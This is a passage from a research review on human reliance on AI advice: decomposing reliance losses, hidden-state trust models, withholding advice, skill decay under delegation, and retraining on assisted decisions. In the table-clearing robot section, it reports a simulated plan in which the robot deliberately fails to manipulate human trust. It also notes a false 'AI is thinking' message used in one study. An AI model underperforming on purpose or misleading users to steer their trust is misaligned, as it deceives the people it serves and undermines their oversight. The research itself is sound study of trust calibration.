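| Participant B: points lost to rate / choice of cases | 3 / 1 | 5 / 8 |

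A calculation that uses hindsight makes Participant A seem to rely too little on the AI, although she followed it at the best rate for the information she had. It also makes most of Participant B's loss seem to come from choosing the wrong cases, because it includes his failure to anticipate errors that nothing in the display could have revealed.

The main results of all three reanalyses use the upper bound, which could exaggerate discrimination loss in the same way. Guo and colleagues repeated the analyses with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions, including that discrimination loss dominated in the LSAT task. This makes the finding more credible, although 20 questions give little data for forming and testing groups.

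In their 2025 paper on complementary information, Guo and colleagues used a predictive statistical model instead of groups. They advise checking the model on held-out data and confirming that its probabilities are calibrated, because the ideal decision-maker treats them as true. This method can use complex material such as written reports. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, they compared radiologists' reports with each of five AI models and found that the reports and the model each contained information the other lacked.

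The later method also lets the ideal decision-maker choose any available action, so it can handle numerical estimates that fall between the person's answer and the AI's. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends this work by training language models to search text for useful information that a decision-maker has not yet used.

### Why researchers need each person's first answer

Researchers can estimate the baseline and the benchmark from separate groups, as long as they have independent answers from people and from the AI. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that these answers must cover a representative set of cases. To estimate the reliance level, researchers also need to know whether each participant's own first answer differed from the AI's.

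Neither Lai and Tan nor Bansal and colleagues recorded what assisted participants would answer before seeing the advice. These participants saw the advice before answering, and the unaided groups consisted of different people. Guo and colleagues therefore modelled the missing first answers using the distribution of unaided people's answers to the same case.

This substitution can make people seem to rely on advice that they ignored. Suppose 60% of unaided people answer a yes-or-no question correctly, the AI answers it correctly, and assisted participants ignore the AI completely. If a researcher pairs each participant with a randomly chosen unaided person, 40% of the pairs will contain a wrong "first answer" that disagrees with the AI. In 60% of those pairs, the participant's final answer will match the AI's, because 60% of participants answer correctly without using the advice. The researcher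 will therefore estimate reliance at 60% when the true level is zero.

The total loss is the benchmark minus the average score, so it doesn't depend on this pairing. The finding that LSAT participants fell well short of the benchmark is therefore more secure than the division of their loss. Individual differences also make the loss harder to divide. Riedl and Weidmann found that, on the LSAT, people varied nearly as much in how readily they followed the AI as in how well they judged the questions, so another person's answer is a poor guide to how much a particular participant relied on the AI.

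The third reanalysis has the same problem. It covers the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which only one group answered before seeing the AI's estimate. Guo and colleagues found that this group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than the group that saw the estimate immediately. Answering first may have helped people follow the AI at a better rate. But the immediate-display group gave no first answers, so part of the difference could come from how the researchers filled them in.

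### Weighing evidence and reaching new answers

The framework assumes that people choose between two answers, but they may instead weigh the evidence behind each one. Kong and colleagues therefore divide the loss differently. They first calculate the accuracy of a person who gives the AI's evidence its proper weight but misjudges how much it overlaps with their own. The gap between this accuracy and the ideal is the loss from misjudging the overlap. Any further loss, which they call the cost of undertrust, comes from giving the AI too little weight.

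Kong and colleagues link undertrust to reliance loss and misjudged overlap to discrimination loss. The match is only approximate, because giving the AI too little weight can also lead people to follow it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person counts the AI's evidence at half its strength, their evidence is independent of the AI's, and both answers were equally likely at the start. If the person is 92% confident in one answer and the AI's confidence in the other is 99%, the person keeps their own answer, although the AI's has a 90% chance of being right. If those confidence levels are instead 60% and 80%, the person follows the AI, although its answer has only a 73% chance of being right. In Guo and colleagues' framework, following the AI in the second case but not the first is a discrimination loss, even though undertrust is the only cause.

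The two sets of losses also differ in that the loss from undertrust can be negative when the AI is weak. A person who double-counts shared evidence may do better by giving a weak AI less than its proper weight. Reliance loss is never negative, because no reliance level has a higher expected score than the ideal one.

Conversation creates a different difficulty, because a person and an AI may reach an answer that neither would have given alone. Riedl and Weidmann studied this with ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with language models. In the 1,395 rounds where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance totaled 147%, compared with 124% for Participant B and 100% for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

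Choosing well between the two answers may not explain all of the benefit. In a related part of the dataset, people did better with the AI than alone even on questions that the AI usually got wrong by itself. The AI may have given the right answer in some of those conversations. But if people and the AI also worked out new answers together, a team could score above the rational benchmark, which is an upper limit only for teams that choose between the two original answers.

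## Trust that changes from round to round

In the four-step loop, the person's decision depends on the case and the AI's suggestion. Suppose two equally skilled doctors see the same patient and the same recommendation to enrol. One has just watched the classifier get ten patients right, and the other has watched it miss two readmissions in a row. The first doctor accepts the recommendation and the second overrides it. Nothing in S1 to S4 accounts for the difference, so it would appear as noise in an analysis that treats each round separately.

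A doctor who has seen the classifier make two bad misses may have learned something about where it fails, and would then respond differently to its suggestions for some patients but not others. The misses may also make the doctor warier of every suggestion. Researchers represent this broader change in trust by adding to the loop a quantity that carries over from one round to the next.

### Trust as a hidden state

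A complete record of a doctor's experience would list every earlier case, suggestion, decision and outcome. The list gets longer each round, and no experiment could collect enough data to estimate a response to every possible history. Researchers therefore summarise the history in one number, θₜ, the person's trust at the start of round t. Trust is a hidden state because nobody can observe it directly, although it affects what people do and what they write on questionnaires. The model needs two rules:

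- **Transition rule.** p(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, eₜ) gives the probability of each new level of trust, where eₜ is what happened in the round, such as a correct or a wrong suggestion.
- **Decision rule.** P(uₜ = h(xₜ) | xₜ, h(xₜ), θₜ) gives the chance that the person follows the suggestion, which now depends on trust as well as on the case.

The decision rule replaces the old S3, and the transition rule runs after S4. Together they assume that θ captures everything relevant about the past. If one doctor's trust fell after an early mistake and another's never rose, the model treats the two doctors alike once their trust is at the same level.

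### The table-clearing robot

An influential version of this model comes from robotics. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a person and a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue, which is like accepting a suggestion, or moves the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object.

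| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

For someone who cares only about the average reward, letting the robot take the glass is worthwhile if the robot's chance of success is above 75%. For the can, the threshold is 67%, and for a bottle, any chance is enough.

In the decision rule, trust first determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object. The belief and the rewards then determine the chance that the person lets it continue:

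b = S(γθ + η), P(continue) = S(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure),

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and γ and η are constants for each object. If b for the glass rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of letting the robot continue rises from 14% to 86%. The same change for a bottle raises it only from 65% to 71%. Trust therefore matters most where a failure would be expensive.

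The transition rule draws the new level of trust from a normal distribution with mean αθ + β, where α and β depend on the outcome. Chen and colleagues estimated both rules from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, more steeply when it had been high. Trust stayed level or dropped slightly when people stepped in.

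Including trust improved the fit to people's decisions only a little. The log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. The model with trust has at least three more adjustable constants, and a rough likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 0.11. These data alone are weak evidence that the decision rule needs trust.

The robot used the two rules to plan. It kept a probability for each level of trust, updated these probabilities as it observed the person, and chose actions for their effect on the total reward. Engineers call this kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planning robot moved the bottles first, when it would lose little reward if an attempt was stopped, and left the glass until trust had grown. A comparison robot that did not account for trust started with the glass because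 it offered the highest reward.

Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points. In the online experiment with 201 participants, people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when they worked with the planning robot. In the experiment with 20 participants and a real robot, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Team rewards were significantly higher in both experiments, although average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the robots.

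The experiments show that the order of the objects matters. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that followed a fixed order from the safest object to the riskiest, so it is unclear whether the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust.

### Why more trust can lower the score

A person should not trust a robot with the glass if the robot nearly always breaks it. Chen and colleagues modeled this case on a computer, with a 90% chance of failure on the glass and a smaller reward for the bottles. The team loses an average of 7.8 points if the person lets this robot take the glass (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9) and none if the person steps in.

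They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The plan that maximised reward began with the can, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person let it continue, the robot failed with the bottles so that the person would be ready to step in at the glass. If the person stopped it at the can, trust was already low and the robot did not need to fail. A plan that maximised trust instead began with the glass, when people were most likely to step in and so would not see the robot fail.

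Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the first plan earned an average reward of −1.36 and the second −1.65. Maximising trust therefore did not maximise performance, at least for simulated people who follow the estimated rules. Real people might respond differently to a robot that keeps dropping bottles, especially if they suspect it is doing so on purpose.

The deliberate failures also show the limits of measuring trust with a single number. The person needs to know that the robot is bad with glasses, but the robot can't tell them. It fails deliberately instead, which lowers their trust in everything it does, including the tasks it does well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a separate measure of trust for each function might be more accurate.

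Later models keep the two rules but change their form. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) applied a hidden-state model to people who receive AI recommendations, and the model predicted their reliance better than several alternatives. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a model that switches between linear equations, so trust can respond more strongly to poor performance than to good, or the reverse. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), which concerns lane changes by self-driving cars, uses two hidden states: a strategy that changes quickly and a belief that changes slowly.

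### Trust and doctors' decisions

Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust in every round of an answer-first experiment. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did in the next round.

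Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a simulated patient. The AI was also simulated. In one version, its stated confidence matched its accuracy. In another, shown only to the public, it was overconfident. The first part of the study had 20 doctors, and 30 members of the public for each version of the science task.

Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three groups, the correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations use averages at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between decisions, so the correlations overstate how well a trust rating predicts a person's next decision.

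Srinivasan and Thomason describe very high and very low trust as a cognitive bias. But these figures could mean that doctors followed more advice of every kind when they trusted the AI more. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may do less harm when the AI is much more accurate than the person.

The comparison also pools rounds from different doctors. Some may trust the AI more throughout and also accept more of its advice for another reason, such as doubts about their own ability. The pattern fits a model in which trust changes behaviour, but the researchers did not control the trust ratings.

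### Help that adapts to trust

The researchers did control how the AI responded to the ratings. When trust was below 5, it added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, giving one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Other participants saw these additions in every round or not at all.

In low-trust rounds, the adaptive explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised final accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. In high-trust rounds, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. When participants received both at the appropriate times, the benefits were cumulative.

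Always showing explanations was less effective and sometimes harmful. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations saw many misleading ones, because the explanations supported the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

A further experiment on the science questions replaced the simulation with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had 30 people in each group.

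| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Both error rates added together, low- and high-trust rounds | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy, low- and high-trust rounds | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The total in the third row would be 100% for people who couldn't tell right suggestions from wrong ones. It is 84% for Participant A, close to the total for the group whose help never changed. The fall to 68% suggests that adapted help made people better at choosing which suggestions to follow, not just more or less likely to follow the AI.

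The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but compared only rounds with low or high trust, and the help itself could change who reached those levels. Few people had enough such rounds to be analyzed individually. When participants saw a supporting explanation, they also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the extra time may have contributed to the benefit.

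A separate test of delays used only the science questions. A compulsory ten-second pause after the advice, imposed when trust was above 8, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice when trust was below 5, did not help. The message was untrue, since the AI did no additional reasoning.

All this depends on people reporting their trust. Asking for the ratings did not seem to change behaviour much. A group that gave no ratings had a final accuracy of 60.2%, compared with 61.9% for people who gave them. But few doctors would rate their software after every patient, so a practical system would have to infer trust from the interaction.

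Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust. One was a simple transition rule that raises the estimate after each correct AI answer and lowers it after each wrong one, giving recent rounds more weight. They tuned the methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The best method, a regression that predicted changes in trust, had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings and so accounted for about a quarter of their variation. No method detected moments of high or low trust well. The F1 score, which falls when a method misses such moments or raises false alarms, never exceeded 0.5 out of 1, so the best-tested form of adaptive help still needs a questionnaire.

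### How far beliefs should move

A transition rule describes how trust changes without specifying how much it should change. Researchers can test this by asking participants how accurate they believe the AI is, instead of asking for a general trust rating, and comparing the answers with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a person begins with a belief that the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the updated belief is

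(S · p₀ + c) / (S + c + f),

where p₀ is the starting belief, here 0.70, and S is its weight, here 10. One wrong answer lowers the belief to 7/11, or 0.64. One correct answer raises it to 8/11, or 0.73. The failure has the larger effect because it was the less expected result. With a weight of 100, the same failure would lower the belief only to 0.69.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used this benchmark in a study of 240 people. Each person did ten rounds of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures, 7,200 rounds in all. The same simulated AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on the three tasks. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

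To estimate the weight S, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct and if it were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the gap between the two beliefs is 1/(S + 1), so someone who says 73% and 64% has an S of about 10. When people's responses were unusable, some analyses assumed a value for S.

People updated in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. In the example, someone updating at half the rate would go from 0.70 to 0.67 after a failure. The slope of actual changes against Bayesian ones was 0.52 with only the strictest set of usable answers, and between 0.47 and 0.49 in the other versions of the analysis. Since S came from people's own predictions, they also changed their minds less than they had said they would.

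Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about three points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they consider the tasks unrelated. That standard is strict, since a person who knows only that the same AI does both jobs has some reason to expect it to plan travel well if it checks grammar well. The carry-over becomes a problem when accuracy differs sharply between tasks, as it did here.

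The study also supports the decision rule. When the analysis included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a ten-point increase in belief was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting the AI answer, and a ten-point increase in self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. Trust in the AI is therefore only one of at least two changing quantities that affect reliance.

### Reports that do not move

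In August 2026, *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed the same 7,200 rounds and found that the reported belief did not change at all in 67.3% of them and changed by less than five points in 76.4%. The overall slope was 0.494, which could suggest that people make a small adjustment each time, but the slope among the reports that moved was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1.

The average therefore combines many reports that did not change with fewer that changed a lot. People were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was far from what they expected. Someone who gives the AI a 90% chance of success is more likely to revise that figure after it fails than after it succeeds.

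*The Belief Update Gate* presents the 0.949 as a description of the data, because selecting the reports that moved leaves out the smallest changes and makes the remaining ones look larger. The figure therefore doesn't show that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention.

A person's belief can also change without their report changing. Suppose a person follows Bayes' rule exactly, starting from 70% with a weight of 10, but always rounds to the nearest ten. After a correct answer, their belief rises to 73%, but they still report 70%. After a wrong answer, their belief falls six points to 64%, but their report falls ten points to 60%. A researcher who saw only the reports might conclude that this person ignores successes and overreacts to failures. People may also leave the slider alone because they are tired or because a small change doesn't seem worth reporting.

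Some people's reports probably never changed because they failed to learn. People whose reports never changed saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else did. By the end of a task, their reported beliefs differed from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else. But someone who had learned and not bothered to report it would produce the same figures.

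More elaborate models did not settle the question, because ten rounds are too few to tell most of the explanations apart. The reanalysis fitted 18 candidate models to each person's ten reports on a task. Among models that predict the whole sequence, one with no updating fitted best in 233 of 656 sequences. The researchers then generated artificial reports from known models and checked whether the fitting procedure could identify which model had produced them. It picked the right model 60% of the time when there was no updating, 40% when successes and failures had different effects, and only 4% when the simulated person reported coarsely.

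### Withholding advice to keep people engaged

If experience changes how people respond to advice, a system may do better to save its advice for the cases where it matters most. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a car that warns its driver of a collision every time they pull into their own garage. The driver learns to ignore the warnings, including important ones.

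In their model, the hidden state θ is engagement, the chance that the person attends to advice and follows it. It changes after each round at a rate η:

- If the AI gives advice and the person would have been right without it, engagement falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice corrects a mistake, or the person ignores it and gets the answer wrong, engagement rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If the AI gives no advice, engagement stays the same after a correct decision and rises in the same way after a wrong one.

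Suppose η is 0.3 and a doctor starts fully engaged. The doctor is always right about familiar cases and right about 30% of unfamiliar ones. After four unnecessary suggestions on familiar cases, engagement has fallen to 0.7⁴, or 0.24. If an unfamiliar case comes next, the doctor follows the advice 24% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgement, so the chance of a correct decision is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3, or 47%. If the AI had made no suggestions on the familiar cases, the chance would be 100%, because the doctor would still be fully engaged and the model assumes that the AI is never wrong.

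The AI can't observe engagement, so it solves a POMDP, as the table-clearing robot did. The solution takes into account how each choice would affect later decisions as well as the current one. In a 100-round simulation that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar cases, 91% of decisions were correct under this plan, compared with 85% when the AI always gave advice and 77% when it never did. In other simulations with the same settings, but with the type of case switching at random, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the advantage over constant advice was only three points.

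The advantage disappeared when people got 80% or fewer of the familiar cases right, because advice was then useful often enough to justify giving it every time. The advantage was also smaller when engagement changed quickly, because people who had stopped listening soon started again.

TeamRules, the method that withholds advice to avoid conflicts, requires the designer to set a fixed penalty for each contradiction. Steyvers and Mayer's model doesn't need a preset penalty, because it measures the harm of unnecessary advice by the later advice that the person ignores.

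But the study had no participants, so it didn't test the model's assumptions. The model assumes that people always know whether they would have been right alone and that they never receive bad advice. Its central assumption is that people become less likely to follow the AI after it agrees with a correct decision, which conflicts with other work. In the model by Amin and colleagues, agreement builds trust and makes people more likely to follow the AI, and Lu and Yin found such an effect when people had no feedback. Both could be true if agreement builds trust at first and becomes tiresome later. A system that wrongly assumes agreement makes people less likely to follow it would withhold advice that builds their trust.

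### Whether the hidden state is trust

A hidden-state model can predict behaviour well even if its hidden state isn't trust. The hidden state could be anything that changes with experience and affects acceptance, such as fatigue, boredom or growing skill at the task. Researchers who call it trust need separate evidence that it is.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. In each trial the robot either asked for help or tried by itself, and the person could interrupt its attempt. The researchers fitted a model with two hidden trust levels, high and low, to the behaviour of 33 people, without using their trust ratings. When an obstacle made the task hard, people let the robot continue 94% of the time at the high level and 43% at the low level.

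They then compared the hidden state with ratings that participants gave after the robot cleared each shelf. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating, and they concluded that the two correspond. This supports calling the hidden state "trust" better than a good fit to behaviour alone would. But the match is between medians, the estimates varied widely at middle ratings, and nobody gave a rating below 3 out of 10. An adaptive system would need to know how much a particular person trusts it at a particular moment, and the model could be wrong about that even if it tracks trust on average.

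The model's account of low trust is also uncertain. The estimated chance that a request for help on a hard task will restore lost trust is 13%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true chance may be zero.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with a robot that used the model and asked for help on hard tasks unless trust was probably high. Their median score was 84, compared with 69 when the robot ignored trust and never asked for help. That robot never asked because trying a hard task was worth an estimated 1.02 points, slightly more than the 1 point for asking. The experiment didn't include a robot that always asked on hard tasks, which would have been almost as reasonable a comparison, so it can't separate the effect of tracking trust from the effect of asking for help more often.

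Biswas and colleagues found that people let the AI answer more often when they had more confidence in it and when they had less confidence in themselves. This suggests caution about models with one hidden state that are fitted only to whether people accept advice, because they would combine the two kinds of confidence. If a doctor grew more self-confident with practice and began to override the classifier, the model's estimate of trust would fall even if the doctor's opinion of the classifier had not changed.

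One response is to define trust as a behaviour. In a game-theory model of users and AI developers, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as checking less often. This makes trust easy to measure, but it also counts someone who stops checking because they are busy as more trusting. And it removes the distinction between trust and reliance, so trust can no longer explain why people rely on an AI.

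A system that only has to predict whether a doctor will read the next alert can use any hidden state that predicts it, whatever that state represents. A designer choosing a remedy needs to know what it represents, because showing the doctor the classifier's track record may restore lost trust but will do little for fatigue. An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one at a time. If practice without the AI raised people's self-confidence, and the model's estimate of their trust in the AI then fell, the hidden state would be measuring something other than trust.

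## Changes in human skill and in the AI over repeated use

Practice can make a doctor better at a task as well as more confident. But the accept-or-solve model keeps the person's unaided accuracy, a, the same in every round, and the loop keeps the AI, h, the same too.

Over months of real use, doctors' skill and the classifier are both likely to change. Doctors gain or lose skill depending on how many cases they work through themselves. Developers retrain the classifier, often on decisions that doctors made with its help.

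### A model of skill and delegation

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks, delegates a share D of them to an AI and does the rest alone. The person's skill, k, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The AI's skill, k_AI, stays fixed. Each task produces a loss of (1 − k)² if the person does it and (1 − k_AI)² if the AI does.

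Skill and delegation change at these rates:

dk/dt = k(1 − k) · [(1 − D)(1 − k) − δDk]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D) · [(1 − k)² − (1 − k_AI)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, and δ sets how strongly skill decays. In the second, people delegate more when the AI performs better than they do and less when it performs worse, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors at the front keep both quantities between 0 and 1. People in this model respond only to current results and don't consider how delegating will affect their future skill.

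If the delegated share D never changed, skill would settle at a single level, (1 − D)/(1 − D + δD). With δ = 2, someone who always delegated 30% of tasks would end up with a skill of 0.54. But when delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, and which one a person reaches depends on where they start. They either reach full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all their skill and delegate everything. The loss happens because someone who is behind the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind.

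### How an early gain becomes a loss

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the model with an AI skill of 0.5, δ = 2 and κ = 3. The person starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. Solving the equations with these values gives the paths below. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Skill without AI | Skill with AI | Share delegated | Loss without AI | Loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
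| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | over 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Delegation helps at first because the AI is better than the person. By about time 0.3, the person who practises on every task has caught up with the person who has AI help. The AI user's skill also rises for a while, so a test at time 2 would show a small improvement on the starting level. That skill then falls as the person delegates more.

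A person with the same initial skill who delegates 20% of tasks instead of 30% ends up with full skill. But if the AI's skill is 0.6 instead of 0.5, that person loses their skill too. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome. A better AI can also lengthen the period in which delegation seems beneficial.

The long-run loss depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually reaches perfect performance. Someone who delegates everything performs as well as the AI, with a loss of 0.25. If practice could raise a doctor's skill only to 0.45, working alone would produce a loss of about 0.30, and full delegation would give better results while the AI was available.

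The model also assumes that people get no practice from a task they delegate, although a doctor who reads the record before accepting a suggestion gets some. In one variation, people learn from the AI's work, and full delegation leaves them with some skill, though less than the AI has. Huang and Vishnoi offer the equations as a qualitative account and have not fitted them to people's behaviour. The model shows how a loss could follow an early gain but does not estimate how often this happens.

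### Performance after the AI is removed

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 participants in total, on how a short period of AI help affects people's later unassisted work. Two trials used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension questions. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then lost access to it and answered three more problems alone. A control group had no AI at any point. Everyone could skip problems.

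The table shows the results for the last three problems, after exclusions.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could solve enough problems by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group, so more weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with a pretest that everyone took without help, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to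 six.

The difference in skipping was not significant in the second trial, so the evidence that AI help makes people give up is less consistent than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. Participants in the fraction trials also earned the same regardless of how many problems they solved, and people with more at stake might persist longer.

How people used the AI may have affected their later performance. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that hints are harmless. Those who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although both had worked alone. These two groups probably differed in some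 way that the pretest did not detect.

Measures of reliance would not have revealed a problem in the fraction trials. The researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions, so accepting its answer was always correct. The problem appeared only when people had to work alone.

The control group had also solved many more problems without help, so the AI group's lower scores may reflect missed practice instead of lost ability. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel harder. Each trial lasted about 15 minutes and people took the test immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect would fade by the next day or grow with months of use.

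### Learning with AI help

AI help can also leave people better at working alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lira and colleagues in which people who practised writing with AI later wrote better without it. The paper also reanalyses a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students practised mathematics with either an ordinary chatbot or a tutor designed to guide them. Both improved the students' practice scores. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than the control group, but the strength of that evidence depends on the statistical method. Students who had used the tutor showed no detectable difference from the control group.

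People can learn an AI's mistakes along with its good advice. In another experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, 86 medical students practised diagnosis with or without a simulated AI that was usually right but always made the same error on one type of case. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI repeated its error but were slightly more accurate on cases like those it had diagnosed correctly. An average score across all cases could hide both effects.

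Feedback may affect what people learn. In a study of 289 medical students, some were told after each decision whether they and the AI were right, and others were not. The groups later differed in their unaided accuracy on one type of case. But the correct answer to every test case of this type was "positive", so students could have scored higher just by giving that answer more often. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore treat the study as evidence that the form of help matters, but not as evidence that students had learned to recognise the disease.

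Some researchers design assistance to build skill. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated driving in which a person and an AI control the car together. Their method estimates how much better a learner would do with help than without it in each situation. The AI steers towards situations where this difference is large, because the learner has something to gain from practice there, and reduces its help once the learner is in them.

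Across two studies with 60 people, this method produced gains in unassisted skill up to seven times larger than ordinary shared control did. Learners also had 50% fewer collisions than people who practised alone. Shared control differs from giving advice because the AI acts on the car directly. A comparable advice system might withhold its suggestion on cases that a junior doctor is almost ready to solve, which would lower the team's score in those rounds but improve the doctor's skill over time.

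### When fact-checkers improved

As people become more skilled, AI help that was once useful can become useless or harmful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study in which online workers checked whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The full set had 1,918 sentences. Workers without help judged 75.1% correctly in the first wave and 82.7% by the third. An AI fact-checker scored 87.7%.

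The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, because people were more accurate than the AI on these. The AI was right about only 60.5% of them. The table shows how workers did on these sentences.

| Help shown to workers | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | No significant difference from no help |
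| The same, with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant difference from no help | 70.0% |

Showing workers evidence without a verdict helped in the second wave but made no detectable difference in the third. The fullest help, which had made no significant difference before, lowered accuracy by about four points in the third wave. One reason may be that following the AI's verdict now reduced accuracy more. On these sentences, unaided workers were about seven points more accurate than the AI in the second wave and nearly 14 points in the third.

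In the third wave, dividing the work still produced higher accuracy than the AI or the majority vote of unaided workers achieved alone. Accuracy was 90.3% when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and the majority vote decided the rest.

It is unclear how much AI help contributed to the workers' improvement. Each wave drew workers from the same pool, but some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks between waves, and others may have left the pool. Nobody had randomly assigned workers to gain experience with or without AI, so they might have improved as much, or more, without it. The study does show that the kind of help that works best can change while the AI stays the same.

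### Training the next AI on assisted decisions

The AI can change too, and an update can make users' knowledge of its errors outdated even if it raises accuracy. Another problem arises when the developer has no independent record of the correct answers. For example, a company may have only doctors' diagnoses to train a diagnostic model on. Once doctors start using the first version, its advice influences their diagnoses, which then become the training labels for the second version.

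Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, set out what happens over repeated rounds of retraining. Let m be the quality of the current model, measured against the truth, and let F(m) be the average quality of the decisions people make with its help. Sühr and colleagues call F the collaborative characteristic function. If each new model reproduces the latest assisted decisions perfectly, then

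mₜ₊₁ = F(mₜ).

The next model is better if people improve on the current model's suggestions, so that F(m) > m, and worse if they make the suggestions worse, so that F(m) < m. A stable point is a quality at which F(m) = m, so retraining no longer changes the model's quality.

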